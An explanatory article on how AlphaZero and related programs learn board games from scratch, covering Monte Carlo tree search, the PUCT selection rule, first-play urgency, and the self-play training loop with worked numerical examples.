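# Learning from scratch by self-play and policy-guided tree search: AlphaZero and its successors

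## What does it mean to learn a game from scratch?

AlphaZero is a game-playing program that the AI company DeepMind described in 2017. It learned to play chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) better than the best human players without studying human games. Its neural network started with random numbers, so its first games were nonsense. The program then played tens of millions of games against itself. At each move, it searched ahead and usually found a better move than the network had proposed, and training adjusted the network to match the search results. Several later programs keep this training loop but drop one or another of AlphaZero's assumptions.

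Learning a game from scratch, or *tabula rasa*, means starting training from random network weights and using no expert examples or earlier data. The designers may still supply the rules of the game, as they did for AlphaZero.

### The vocabulary, on a tic-tac-toe board

Tic-tac-toe illustrates most of the terms. A *state* is a board position and whose turn it is. An *action* is a legal move, such as a mark in an empty square. The *reward* comes at the end of the game: +1 for the winner, −1 for the loser, 0 for a draw. Earlier moves receive no reward, so it is hard to tell which of the winner's moves contributed to the win.

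A *policy* is a rule for choosing moves that gives each legal action in a state a probability. A complete beginner's policy in tic-tac-toe gives each of the nine opening squares a probability of 1/9. The *value* of a state is the result a player can expect from it, which depends on how both sides play afterwards. Under perfect play the empty board is worth 0, because the game ends in a draw. If both sides move at random, it is worth about +0.3 to the first player, who wins more often because of the extra mark.

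All possible continuations form the *game tree*. The empty board is the root, nine branches leave it, eight leave each of the next positions, and so on. The number of branches at a position is its *branching factor*. There are at most 9 × 8 × … × 1 = 362,880 ways to fill the board, so a computer can work backward through the whole tree. It marks each finished game with its reward, then gives every earlier position the best value the player to move can reach. This procedure, called minimax, plays tic-tac-toe perfectly without any learning.

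A *neural network* is a function with many adjustable values, called weights. Training changes the weights slightly so that the output for a given input moves closer to a target. Tic-tac-toe hardly needs a network, because its nine squares with three possible contents allow at most 3⁹ = 19,683 boards, and a table could hold a value for each. Go has around 10¹⁷⁰ positions, according to the estimate in Plaat's (2020) textbook on reinforcement learning in games, *Learning to Play*, which is too many for any table. A network can produce a usable estimate for a position it was not trained on, because training on other positions has adjusted the same weights. A network that outputs move probabilities is called a *policy network*, and a prediction of the game's result is called a *value estimate*.

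*Self-play* is a way to produce training targets. The current system plays both sides of a game, and the result becomes the label for every position in it. Even random tic-tac-toe games are informative, because a player who opens in the centre wins more often than one who opens on an edge. A policy that shifts towards the centre produces slightly better games, which give slightly better labels.

Researchers measure a player's strength with *Elo* ratings, which depend only on results between players. A player rated D points above an opponent is expected to win a share 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400)) of their games, which is about 75% for a 200-point lead and about 91% for a 400-point lead.

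### Why brute force and imitation both fell short in Go

With b legal moves per position and a game d moves long, the tree holds roughly bᵈ sequences. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016), which introduced DeepMind's program AlphaGo, gives b as about 35 and d as about 80 for chess, and b as about 250 and d as about 150 for Go. That makes about 10¹²³ sequences for chess and 10³⁶⁰ for Go. The standard pruning method, alpha-beta search, skips branches that cannot change the answer. At best, it examines the square root of the full tree. In Plaat's example, that means a thousand final positions instead of a million, but for Go it still leaves 10¹⁸⁰. Exhaustive methods have solved smaller games such as checkers, which has about 10¹⁸ positions. In 2007, Jonathan Schaeffer's team proved that perfect play in checkers leads to a draw.

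Larger games need shortcuts. A program can stop after a few moves and replace the rest of the tree with an estimate of the value, or it can look only at the moves that some policy rates as likely. The first shortcut worked well in chess, where counting the pieces on each side already gives a fair idea of who is ahead. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, evaluated 200 million positions a second with a more elaborate formula of that kind. Go positions are harder to evaluate because stones never move once placed, strong players rarely capture many of them, and a stone's effect may appear only many moves beyond the point where the search stops. Nobody found a hand-written formula for Go that was both quick and good, and programs built on the chess design stayed at amateur level.

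The other shortcut is imitation, in which a network learns from game records which moves experts play. Silver, Huang and colleagues trained one on 30 million positions from an online Go server. On games it had not seen, it predicted the expert's move 57.0% of the time, against 44.4% for the best earlier result. But a network that predicts expert moves well can still lose most of its games. The best previous network trained purely by imitation won 11% of its games against Pachi, an open-source program of solid amateur strength. Silver and colleagues then trained their imitation network further by playing it against earlier versions of itself and rewarding wins. The new network beat the original in more than 80% of games. The two had the same structure, so the difference came from the training goal.

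A program that copies human experts also copies their errors. Gerald Tesauro, the IBM researcher who built the backgammon program TD-Gammon, observed in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (1995) that backgammon and Othello experts had, over twenty years, abandoned beliefs they once held almost unanimously. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues at DeepMind later came close to testing this directly in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017). They trained one network on human games and a second, of identical design, by self-play from random weights. The human-trained network remained better at predicting human moves, but the self-taught player was beating it within 24 hours of training.

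### Search with random playouts

Before AlphaGo, the strongest Go programs could already judge moves without a formula for evaluating positions. In 1993 the physicist Bernd Brügmann wrote a program that judged a move by finishing the game many times with random moves and averaging the results. Each random continuation is called a playout or rollout. The method requires only the rules of the game. The program played slightly better than chance, and for ten years most of the field treated the method as a curiosity.

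In 2006 Rémi Coulom introduced *Monte Carlo tree search* (MCTS), which builds a tree of possible continuations of the game, one simulation at a time. In each simulation, the program starts at the current position and chooses branches through the existing tree. When it reaches the edge, it adds a new position and plays a random game from there to the end. It then goes back up the path, adding one to the *visit count* of every branch it used and one to the win count of each branch where the player who made that move won.

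The rule for choosing branches does most of the work. The best-known one, UCT, which Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári published in 2006, gives each move j the score

$$\frac{w_j}{n_j} + C\sqrt{\frac{\ln n}{n_j}}$$

where w_j is its number of wins, n_j its visit count, n the visit count of the position above it, and C a constant that sets how much to explore. The first term favours moves that have done well. The second favours moves the search has neglected.

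In tic-tac-toe, the nine opening moves can be treated as three: centre, corner and edge. Suppose C = 1 and one playout from each gives a win for the centre, a win for the corner and a loss for the edge. With n = 3, the centre and corner both score 1 + √(ln 3) ≈ 2.05 and the edge scores 1.05. If the fourth simulation goes to the centre and loses, the centre has one win in two visits and scores 0.5 + √(ln 4 / 2) ≈ 1.33. The corner has risen to 2.18, so the fifth simulation goes there. The edge can still be chosen later, because its score rises as ln n grows and its visit count stays the same. When time runs out, the program plays the move with the most visits rather than the one with the highest win rate, which may rest on a few lucky playouts.

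Kocsis and Szepesvári proved that with enough simulations this search converges to the minimax answer, but it may need a great many. Suppose a tic-tac-toe player ignores a threat, leaving four empty squares, one of which wins at once for the opponent. A random opponent picks that square one time in four, so the blunder looks better than it is until the search has visited the replies often enough to correct the estimate. With 250 replies instead of four, this takes much longer. Go programmers therefore made the playouts less random, using hand-made patterns of stones and policies trained on expert moves. This brought their programs to strong amateur play on the full board, but it also reintroduced human knowledge. AlphaZero and its direct predecessor, AlphaGo Zero, use no playouts. A network estimates the value of each new position, and a variant of the selection rule called PUCT also takes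 account of the network's move probabilities.

### From Samuel's checkers to AlphaZero

Self-play is much older than AlphaZero. Arthur Samuel of IBM wrote a checkers program that improved by playing a copy of itself. One copy adjusted its evaluation formula during the game while the other kept its formula fixed, and when the first won, the second took over its settings. In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959), Samuel reported that after eight to ten hours of machine playing time the program played better than he did. He had supplied the rules, a "sense of direction" (a preference for winning sooner and losing later), and a list of features that might matter, whose weights the program had to learn. The program also learned from book games. In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* (1967), Samuel reported that it still could not outplay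 checkers masters.

TD-Gammon came closer to learning from scratch. Its first version started from random weights, and its only input was the number of checkers at each point of the board. The network picked the moves for both sides, and after each move the training rule adjusted it to bring its earlier estimates of the outcome closer to its latest one. Early games could last thousands of moves, compared with 50 or 60 in human games. After 200,000 games, a network with 40 hidden units roughly matched Neurogammon, Tesauro's previous program, which had learned from recorded expert games and used hand-designed features. This was a striking result for 1995, but the knowledge-free version got no stronger. The versions that came close to the world's best players also took Neurogammon's features as input.

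AlphaGo went through several versions, which differ in how much human material they used.

| Program | First shown | Training began from | Hand-made input features | Playouts in the search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | October 2015 | human games | yes | yes |
| AlphaGo Lee | March 2016 | human games | yes | yes |
| AlphaGo Master | January 2017 | human games | yes | yes |
| AlphaGo Zero | October 2017 | random weights | no | no |
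| AlphaZero | December 2017 | random weights | no | no |

The first two versions of AlphaGo are named after the professionals they beat, the European champion Fan Hui and Lee Sedol, winner of 18 international titles. Both used separate policy and value networks, while Master and later versions use a single network for both. AlphaGo Zero beat the Lee version 100–0. Master complicates the claim that human data holds programs back. It used the same learning algorithm and network design as Zero but began from human games, and it won 60 straight online games against top professionals. Zero later beat Master, but the two also differ in input features and playouts, so the match does not isolate the effect of starting from human games. The comparison of two identical networks is cleaner evidence of that effect.

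AlphaZero extended AlphaGo Zero's method from Go to chess and shogi. Silver, Hubert and colleagues presented it in the 2017 preprint *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, and a paper in *Science* followed in 2018.

### What "from scratch" leaves in

The AlphaGo Zero team was unusually careful here. Silver and colleagues listed every piece of Go knowledge the program used, openly or implicitly:

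1. Perfect knowledge of the rules. The search uses them to work out the position after each move, to list the legal moves and to score finished games. A game ends when both players pass, or after 722 moves.
2. A scoring rule. Human scoring conventions give no clear answer when a game stops before the players have settled their borders, so training used Tromp–Taylor scoring, which always gives one. Evaluation matches used the Chinese rules.
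3. A grid-shaped input. The network receives the board as a 19 × 19 image, and its design comes from image recognition.
4. The board's symmetries. A Go position means the same thing rotated or reflected. The team added all such versions of each position to the training data, and the search turned positions at random before the network evaluated them. Swapping the colours also changes almost nothing, so the network always sees the board from the side of the player to move.

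AlphaZero kept everything on the list except most of the fourth item, the use of rotation and reflection. Chess lacks these symmetries because pawns move in only one direction and castling differs between the kingside and queenside. Silver and colleagues stopped using them for Go too, but still presented the board from the current player's side. They kept Tromp–Taylor scoring for Go and counted overlong chess and shogi games as draws. Their own list has five items because a general program needs some things a Go program does not. The rules also shape the network's input and output, including castling rights, repetitions and how each piece moves, and the typical number of legal moves sets the size of the random noise that makes self-play try unusual moves.

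The list does not include a ban on filling one's own eyes, the enclosed empty points that keep a group of stones alive. Every earlier Go program had this ban because filling an eye is nearly always a disaster. AlphaGo Zero had to learn to avoid doing so.

The search has settings, such as how strongly it explores. Silver and colleagues tuned these for AlphaGo Zero using a network from a preliminary run, then tuned them again for the 40-day run using the network from the 3-day run. Both runs count as learning from scratch because they began from random weights, and a few tuned numbers contain very little information compared with millions of weights. Still, the settings reflected earlier experience of Go. Except for the exploration noise, AlphaZero used the same search settings for all three games, which is decent evidence that the method does not depend on tuning for each game.

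### The conditions that board games satisfy

Silver and colleagues described their approach as most directly applicable to "zero-sum games of perfect information". More specifically, chess, shogi and Go meet five conditions, and AlphaZero relies on all of them.

The rules are known, and a computer can apply them exactly. The search can therefore simulate a line of play thousands of times, and every position it reaches is the one those moves would produce in a real game.

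The actions are discrete and few enough to list. AlphaZero uses a network to assign probabilities to 362 moves in Go, 4,672 in chess and 11,259 in shogi, then sets the probabilities of illegal moves to zero. In the video game StarCraft, estimates of the number of available actions range from 10⁵⁰ to 10²⁰⁰.

In chess, shogi and Go, both players can see the whole position, which contains all the information relevant to choosing a move when combined with enough history to detect repetitions. In poker, the opponent's cards matter too, but they are hidden.

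The two players have exactly opposed interests, so +1 for one is −1 for the other. A single value estimate therefore serves both players, with its sign reversed for the opponent, and the search can use the same network for the opponent's moves.

Finally, the game ends with a clear score that the program can compute for itself. This score is the only outside measure of good play in training. Even for Go, the designers had to choose a scoring rule that a computer could apply to unfinished borders.

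## How does the policy network guide the search?

AlphaZero knows the rules of the game, so it can simulate any line of play before choosing a move, but it has time to simulate very few. Silver and colleagues reported that it ran 800 simulations per move during training. Splitting these evenly among the roughly 250 legal moves in a typical Go position would give each move about three simulations and leave almost none for the replies. AlphaZero instead uses the policy network to choose where most of the simulations go.

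The search uses the network's move probabilities as its *prior*, a first guess at which moves are worth exploring. It judges the positions it reaches using the value estimate, which runs from −1 (a certain loss for the player to move) to +1 (a certain win).

### One simulation, step by step

Each edge of the search tree is a move. According to Silver and colleagues, AlphaGo Zero stores four numbers on every edge:

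- N is the visit count.
- W, the total value, is the sum of the estimates that simulations through the move brought back.
- Q, the average value, is W divided by N.
- P, the prior, comes from the network and stays fixed during the search.

In the *selection* phase, a simulation starts at the root, scores every legal move, and follows the highest-scoring one. It repeats this at each position until it reaches one not yet in the tree. At the opponent's turns, it applies the same rule to values stored from the opponent's side, so the search assumes that the opponent also looks for good moves.

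Next, in the *expansion* step, the program adds the new position to the tree, with one edge per legal move. Each edge starts with N, W and Q at zero and takes its P from the network. The same network call provides the *evaluation*, a value estimate v for the new position, which replaces the random playout. If the game is over at that position, the program uses the actual result instead of an estimate.

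In the last step, *backup*, the program walks back up the path to the root, and on each edge it adds 1 to N, adds v to W and recomputes Q. The sign of v flips from each edge to the next because the players alternate.

In a match, AlphaGo Zero plays the most visited move, as older MCTS programs did. It also keeps the part of the tree below that move and reuses it in the next search.

### The selection rule

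The score that steers each simulation comes from a rule called PUCT:

$$Q(a) + c \cdot P(a) \cdot \frac{\sqrt{N_{\text{total}}}}{1 + N(a)}$$

Here N_total is the number of visits to all moves from the position. The average value and the constant c play the same roles as in UCT, but the second term, the bonus, also depends on the prior. The bonus is large for a move with a high prior and few visits, and it shrinks as the move is visited more.

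Suppose the exploration constant c is 1.5 and a position has three moves with 16 visits in total. If the policy network gives move A a prior probability of 0.6, and move A has 10 visits and an average value of 0.10, its bonus is 1.5 × 0.6 × √16 / (1 + 10) ≈ 0.33. Its score is the average value plus the bonus, or 0.43.

| Move | Visits | Average value | Prior | Score | Score if all priors were equal |
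|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0.10 | 0.6 | 0.43 | 0.28 |
| B | 5 | 0.30 | 0.3 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| C | 1 | 0.20 | 0.1 | 0.50 | 1.20 |

The next simulation goes to B because the network gave C a low prior. With equal priors, it would go to C, because C has only one visit.

Suppose the simulation through B reaches a new position that the network rates at +0.6 for the player choosing between A, B and C. B's total value rises from 1.5 to 2.1. B now has six visits, so its average becomes 0.35 and its new score is about 0.62, and the next simulation goes through B again. If the network had rated the position at −0.6, B's average would have dropped to 0.15 and its score to 0.42, and the next simulation would have gone through C, whose score is now 0.51.

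If every move had the same average value, only the bonuses would matter, and the search would keep them roughly equal by making 1 + N proportional to P. Wu (2019) points out this property in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, which introduced the open-source Go program KataGo. The search therefore starts by reproducing the network's probabilities and departs from them only where the values it finds differ.

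UCT, from Kocsis and Szepesvári's *Bandit based Monte-Carlo Planning*, has no prior, so its bonus depends on visit counts alone. With its constant set to 1, it would score the three moves in the table 0.63, 1.04 and 1.87 and choose C. It also gives an untried move an infinite score, so it must try every legal move once before it tries any move twice, whereas PUCT can leave most moves untried. In Go, trying every move once would take almost a third of an 800-simulation search at the root alone, and UCT would have to do the same at every position further down.

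Christopher Rosin proposed adding a predictor to such a rule in 2011, and the Chessprogramming wiki explains the name as "Predictor" plus UCB, the family of rules to which UCT belongs. DeepMind's version also changed the bonus so that it grows with the square root of the total visits, rather than the square root of their logarithm as in UCT, and falls faster as a move's own visits increase. Charles University's *NPFL122, Lecture 10* (2021) notes that no AlphaZero paper gave a reason for this change, though other researchers later worked out what the new rule optimises.

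The number c also grows slowly with the number of visits to the position. In the pseudocode DeepMind released with its final paper, copied in erenon (2018), *Pseudo code of Alpha Zero*, c starts at 1.25 and reaches 1.29 after 800 visits and about 5.2 after a million. The growth matters only in long searches. Leela Chess Zero, a volunteer project that rebuilt AlphaZero for chess, had used a fixed c, and the team suspected this was why its program would settle on one move in large searches and never switch (Lc0, 2018).

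### Breadth and depth

Silver, Huang and colleagues described AlphaGo's two networks as a way to reduce the breadth and depth of the search tree. The prior reduces the breadth because moves with a low prior get few simulations or none. The value estimate reduces the depth by replacing a search through the rest of the game.

If the priors concentrate on five moves in each Go position, and the value estimates are good enough to stop ten moves ahead, the search has 5¹⁰ sequences to consider, or about 10 million. Considering every legal move to the same depth would give about 10²⁴. The real search has no fixed limits on width or depth. It goes much deeper along moves that keep scoring well and abandons others after evaluating them once. The effects of the priors and the value estimates also overlap, since a bad value narrows the search as effectively as a low prior. An experiment on the board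 game Hex measured the prior's contribution separately.

Stopping early makes the search depend on a network that may badly misjudge any single position. Silver and colleagues argued in the AlphaZero preprint that averaging the network's estimates over a large subtree helps, because errors in different directions tend to cancel. Alpha-beta search, which takes the best value at each turn, passes the largest error up to the root. The argument is sensible, but the preprint contains no experiment that isolates the effect.

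Averaging also makes the search slow to lower a move's value after finding a refutation. Suppose a move has 50 visits and an average of 0.30 when the search finds a reply that wins for the opponent. The selection rule sends almost every later simulation of the move to that reply, and each returns −1, but it still takes 15 of them to bring the average down to zero.

### When the prior is wrong

A low prior delays a move but does not exclude it, because the bonus of an untried move keeps growing with the total number of visits. With two moves, c = 1.5 and a default value of 0 for an untried move, a move with a 1% prior gets its first simulation after about 100 simulations if the favourite's average value is 0, and after about 190 if it is 0.1. In general, when the favourite's average value equals the default, the number of simulations before a move is first tried is about one divided by its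 prior.

The search's next choices depend on the value estimate. Suppose the favourite's value is 0 and the neglected move evaluates to 0.2 each time the search visits it. The neglected move then receives about the next 85 simulations, and by around 220 simulations in total it has more visits than the favourite, despite a prior of 99 to 1 against it.

Suppose the first estimate is −0.2. The first visit also halves the move's bonus, by raising its visit count from 0 to 1, so the second visit does not come until about simulation 1,070, after an 800-simulation search would have ended. A low prior can therefore delay a good move's first visit, and a poor first evaluation can then delay its second, for example when the move's benefit appears only several moves later. Wu saw this in informal tests with KataGo, where a good move with a low prior could get a negative first evaluation and stay undiscovered.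 KataGo's training now guarantees a minimum number of simulations to any root move that has received at least one.

The best-known case of a search choosing a move with a low prior probability is move 37 in the second game of AlphaGo's 2016 match against Lee Sedol. Google reported that the move had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being played by a human. This estimate came from AlphaGo's policy network, which was first trained on human expert games and whose probabilities also guided the search. About 325 points on the board were still empty, so a random choice would have picked this move about 0.3% of the time, some thirty times the network's estimate.

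In the two-move calculation, a prior of 1 in 10,000 means the search first tries the move after about 10,000 simulations if the favourite's value is 0, and after about 460,000 if it is 0.1. AlphaGo's search differed in some details, such as including random playouts in its values, so these figures only indicate the scale, but they show why a short search would have missed the move. The version that played Lee ran on 48 of Google's TPU chips and could search for much longer than a program in training.

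The prior in this version of AlphaGo came largely from human play and gave the move a low probability, so the reason to play it had to come from what the search found further down the tree. Fan Hui, the professional whom AlphaGo had beaten in 2015, wrote for Google Arts & Culture that AlphaGo's decisions are "unencumbered by the tradition, theory, and teaching of human play", which overstates this version's independence from human play.

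The same mechanism can make the search overlook an opponent's strong move. Google put the chance of Lee's move 78 in the fourth game at 1 in 10,000 too, and Lee won that game. AlphaGo's search also used the policy network to predict its opponent's replies, so it would have spent few simulations on a move to which the network gave such a low probability. This is a plausible explanation of the loss, although Google does not give it as the cause in its account.

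### What is an untried move worth?

The 1% example assumed that an untried move has a value of 0. Q is an average over visits, so it is undefined for an untried move, and the designer has to choose a value, called *first-play urgency*. This choice can redirect a large share of the search.

The AlphaGo Zero paper gives unexamined moves a value of 0 on a scale from −1 to +1, as if the game were even. This is harmless when the position is roughly level. In a losing position, every examined move has a negative value, so the unexamined ones look better. In the two-move example, the search first tries the 1% move after only 16 simulations if the favourite's value is −0.3, compared with about 100 if it is 0.

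*What the FPU?* (2024), a developer's report on a program for five in a row, describes the consequence. The second player is at a disadvantage in that game, and on that player's turns the search visited hundreds of unlikely moves once each. The developer estimated that this used more than 200 of the 400 to 800 simulations in the budget, on half of all turns in the tree. The program still learned to play well.

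AlphaZero appears to have used a much harsher default, counting an unvisited move as a loss, although sources disagree. In DeepMind's pseudocode, an unvisited move returns 0. The code converts a value to the other player's side by computing 1 − v, which makes sense only if values run from 0 for a loss to 1 for a win. The Lc0 team also read the 0 as a loss in December 2018, when it compared its program with the newly published code. Lc0's *Alphazero Primer* and *What the FPU?* both describe it as a draw.

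With these settings, a move with a 1% prior in an even position with two legal moves would get its first visit only after about 1,600 simulations, twice as many as AlphaZero ran per move in training. Whether the search visited such a move in training would therefore depend on the random noise that AlphaZero adds to the priors at the root.

Lc0 and KataGo use something in between: the value of the parent position minus a penalty that grows as the search tries the moves with high priors. According to the Lc0 primer, the remaining moves have low priors and are probably worse than those already examined. In KataGo the penalty is 0.2 times the square root of the total prior of the moves tried so far. When those moves hold 64% of the prior probability, an untried move is valued 0.16 below the parent position.

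The five-in-a-row program's developer also tried to estimate the default value for untried moves from data. A linear fit to about 100,000 self-play positions gave a move's eventual value as roughly 0.7 times the value of the position, plus 0.4 times the prior, minus 0.2. For a 1% move in a position worth −0.3, the estimate is about −0.41, far from 0. This evidence comes from one game and one program, and a more accurate default does not guarantee better learning. If the default is too low, the search tries fewer unlikely moves, and training may miss some good ones.

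### Fewer positions

Stockfish, the open-source program that won the 2016 Top Chess Engine Championship, used alpha-beta search and a hand-tuned evaluation formula. When Silver and colleagues first matched it against AlphaZero, Stockfish searched 70 million positions a second, almost 900 times as many as AlphaZero's 80,000. In shogi, the leading program, Elmo, searched 35 million a second and AlphaZero 40,000. The final version of the work, *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018), reported 60 million for Stockfish and 60,000 for AlphaZero in chess. AlphaZero still beat Stockfish with a tenth of the thinking time, when it searched about one ten-thousandth as many positions.

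Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018) write in *AlphaZero*, on DeepMind's website, that a grandmaster considers hundreds of moves per decision, AlphaZero tens of thousands, and a conventional engine tens of millions.

These ratios alone are a poor measure of selectivity. AlphaZero evaluated each position with a pass through a deep network on a TPU, while Stockfish computed a sum of weighted features on an ordinary processor. Stockfish was selective too, with many hand-written rules for skipping or shortening unpromising lines. AlphaZero's evaluations were also better informed, which would help even if its search were no more selective. The preprint stated that AlphaZero compensates for its lower speed by focusing on the most promising variations, but the final paper changed this to "may compensate".

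Searching even 60,000 positions a second requires changing the procedure described above. The chips are efficient only when they evaluate many positions together, but the selection rule works properly only when each simulation finishes before the next begins. If the rule were left unchanged, all the simulations in a batch would follow the same path. AlphaGo Zero avoids this with a *virtual loss*, which counts a simulation as a defeat while it waits for its evaluation and so steers the next simulations elsewhere. Lc0 raises only the visit count, not the average value. Its choice of positions is closer to that of a one-at-a-time search, but more of the simulations in a batch reach the same position.

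The final paper shows snapshots of AlphaZero's search tree, from 100 simulations up to a million, for one position from a game against Stockfish. AlphaZero considered pushing its c-pawn and eventually pushed its d-pawn. At 60,000 positions a second, a million simulations take about 17 seconds.

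## How does the system learn from its own games?

AlphaZero trains its network only on how many simulations each move received in each search and on the result of each finished game. The trained network then guides the searches that produce the next games.

### The training loop

AlphaGo Zero's training repeats four steps. Silver and colleagues ran the steps in parallel, but they are easier to follow in order:

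1. The program plays both sides of a game, with a full search before every move.
2. For each position s it stores the *search policy* π, the share of the simulations that went to each move. When the game ends it adds the result z, which is +1 if the player to move at s went on to win and −1 if that player lost.
3. Training draws stored positions at random, 2,048 at a time, and adjusts the weights so that the network's move probabilities p come closer to π and its value estimate v comes closer to z.
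4. The new weights go into the network that plays the next games.

A 200-move game of Go produces 200 search policies but only one result, which labels all 200 positions. To save computation, AlphaGo Zero resigns games that look lost. A mistaken resignation would label a winnable game as a loss, so the program plays 10% of its games to the end without resigning. Silver and colleagues used those games to set the resignation threshold so that fewer than 5% of resignations were mistaken.

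### The loss for one position

Training lowers a single number, the *loss*, which measures how far the network's outputs are from their targets:

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^\top \log \mathbf{p} + c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The term (z − v)² is the squared error of the value estimate. The term −π·log p is the cross-entropy, found by multiplying the logarithm of each move's probability by that move's share of the simulations, adding the products and reversing the sign. It is smallest when p equals π. In the last term, c is 0.0001 and ‖θ‖² is the sum of the squares of all the network's weights, θ. This term discourages large weights, which often appear when a network memorises its examples.

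Suppose a position has three legal moves, A, B and C. The network gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and values the position at 0.2. An 800-simulation search then visits A 200 times, B 560 times and C 40 times, and the player to move goes on to win. The middle column shows the network's outputs after some further training.

| | Before | After | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of A, B, C | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.5, 0.4, 0.1 | 0.25, 0.70, 0.05 |
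| Value estimate | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1 |
| Value term of the loss | 0.64 | 0.49 | 0 |
| Policy term of the loss | 1.09 | 0.93 | 0.75 |

The policy term cannot fall below 0.75 here, because the search divided its visits among different moves. If the squares of all the weights added up to 2,000, the last term would add 0.2.

The network should not assign this position a value of 1, since one win is weak evidence. If the player to move wins 70% of the games that pass through similar positions, the average squared error is lowest at v = 0.4, the average result when a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1. Go has no draws under its usual scoring, so AlphaGo Zero's value estimate is equivalent to a probability of winning. AlphaZero sets z to 0 for a draw and estimates the expected result.

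A network can learn its values from its own later estimates instead of final results, as TD-Gammon did. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play*, Boige, Boumaza and Scherrer (2026) tested a simple version of that idea, in which the target for a position is the best value the network finds one move ahead. They compared it with their own AlphaZero implementation on Connect Four and 7×7 Hex, where perfect solvers supply the true values. With the same amount of training data, the one-move targets gave more accurate values, probably because a final result also reflects every mistake and exploratory move later in that game. But tree search was still useful for turning good values into good moves, and both games are far smaller than chess.

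### Starting from random weights

At first the network's outputs contain no information about the game, so the initial information comes from the rules. A simulation that reaches a finished game returns the true result instead of an estimate.

Suppose a chess position has 30 legal moves, one of which is checkmate. An untrained network might give every move the same prior and value every position at 0. With 800 simulations, an exploration constant of 1.25 and a default value of 0 for untried moves, the search tries each of the 29 other moves once and uses the remaining 771 simulations on the mate. The training target for the mating move is then 0.96, up from the network's prior of 0.03.

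The opening gets no such correction. From the starting position, 800 evenly spread simulations look only two or three moves ahead and never reach the end of a game. The stored search policy therefore comes from the random weights, and *Improved Reinforcement Learning with Curriculum* (West, Maire and colleagues, 2019) calls such examples uninformed. The result of the game still gives some information about the opening, but only a little when both sides play almost at random.

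Accurate values spread backwards from the end of the game. Once the network can recognise positions one move from mate, a search that starts three moves from mate can use those estimates without reaching the end. The search results then train the network on these earlier positions, and the process repeats towards the opening. West and colleagues describe this as a "visibility horizon" that grows with training.

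The order in which AlphaZero learned chess fits this picture only loosely, because some features of a position predict the result long before the game ends. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) tried to reproduce the network's value estimates from human chess concepts at many points in training. Early on, the estimates depended mainly on material, the pieces each side has left. King safety and mobility became important only much later. In Go, AlphaGo Zero's games after three hours of training were mostly about capturing stones. By 19 hours, they showed an understanding of territory and of which groups of stones can survive. AlphaGo Zero learned ladders, capturing sequences that can run across the whole board, much later, although human beginners learn them early.

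Several researchers have tried to shorten this early phase. West and colleagues left opening positions out of training at first. In a simplified form of Racing Kings, a chess variant in which the first king to reach the far side wins, their program initially played about 90% of each game at random and searched only the last tenth. It searched more of each game as training went on. Early in training, it learned faster than an unmodified program in both Racing Kings and Reversi. Part of the gain came from the random moves, which take almost no computation, but the program also improved more per training step. The unmodified program caught up in every experiment. In Racing Kings, the modified program lost some strength, on average, around the time it began searching the full game.

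*Warm-Start AlphaZero Self-Play Search Enhancements* (Wang, Preuss and Plaat, 2020) instead used older search methods for the first 5 of 100 training rounds. It used random playouts in place of the network's value estimates, and also RAVE, which credits a move with the results of simulations in which it appeared later. A blend of both with the network's estimate, with the network's share rising over the 5 rounds, did best on 6×6 versions of Connect Four, Othello and Gobang (four in a row on an open board). In Gobang, most of the assisted programs finished about 150 Elo above the unassisted one, while playouts alone made little difference in Othello. The advantage remained after 100 rounds, but those rounds contained only 5,000 games. Neither experiment is evidence that a long training run would end up stronger.

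The starting weights matter too, even though they are random. Braun (2026), in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, trained a chess program from scratch in 2.5 days on one machine with eight GPUs. One of his untrained network designs gave its top three moves a combined probability of about 0.11, while another put nearly all the probability on a single move. Neither had any chess knowledge, but their first games would have been very different. He rescaled the designs so that they all started with probability spread similarly across moves.

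Values spread back from the end of the game, so errors in the final labels do too. Braun's program cut games off after 250 moves, counting both sides' moves, and had to estimate their results. Braun played some of these games past the limit to see which estimate came closest to the real outcome. At a later stage of training, a fresh search of the position at the cutoff had a Brier score (a squared error of predicted probabilities) of 0.193, compared with 0.388 for an estimate from counting pieces, so he switched to the search.

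### Keeping the games varied

A program that always played its most visited move would tend to repeat the same game until its weights changed. AlphaGo Zero varies its games with two sources of randomness.

The simpler one is *temperature*, written τ. The program plays each move with a probability proportional to N^(1/τ), where N is the move's visit count. At τ = 1, the visit counts of 560, 200 and 40 from the three-move example give B a 70% chance, A 25% and C 5%. At τ = 0.5, B's chance rises to 88%, and as τ approaches 0 the program always plays B. AlphaGo Zero uses τ = 1 for the first 30 moves of each self-play game and a value close to 0 for the rest.

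Temperature cannot help with a move the search never visits, so AlphaGo Zero also adds noise to the priors at the root:

$$P(a) = 0.75\,p_a + 0.25\,\eta_a$$

Here p_a is the network's probability for move a, and η is a set of random probabilities drawn anew for each search. They come from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way of drawing random numbers that add up to 1. The distribution's parameter is 0.03 in Go, which makes the draws very uneven. On an empty board, about 20 of the 362 moves receive around 90% of the noise, and these moves change from search to search.

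If a move with a prior of 0.0001 gets 10% of the noise, its prior rises to about 0.025, and the search first visits it after roughly 40 simulations instead of about 10,000. The search can still abandon the move if it turns out badly. For AlphaZero, Silver and colleagues set the noise parameter to 0.3 in chess and 0.15 in shogi, which both have fewer legal moves than Go.

Both kinds of randomness affect the training data. A weak move chosen by temperature sampling can lose the game, and all the earlier positions are then labelled as losses for the player who made it. Noise makes the search visit some poor moves, and the network learns to copy those visits as part of the search policy. Braun's program forces extra simulations onto neglected moves, then removes the visits that came only from forcing before it stores the policy target.

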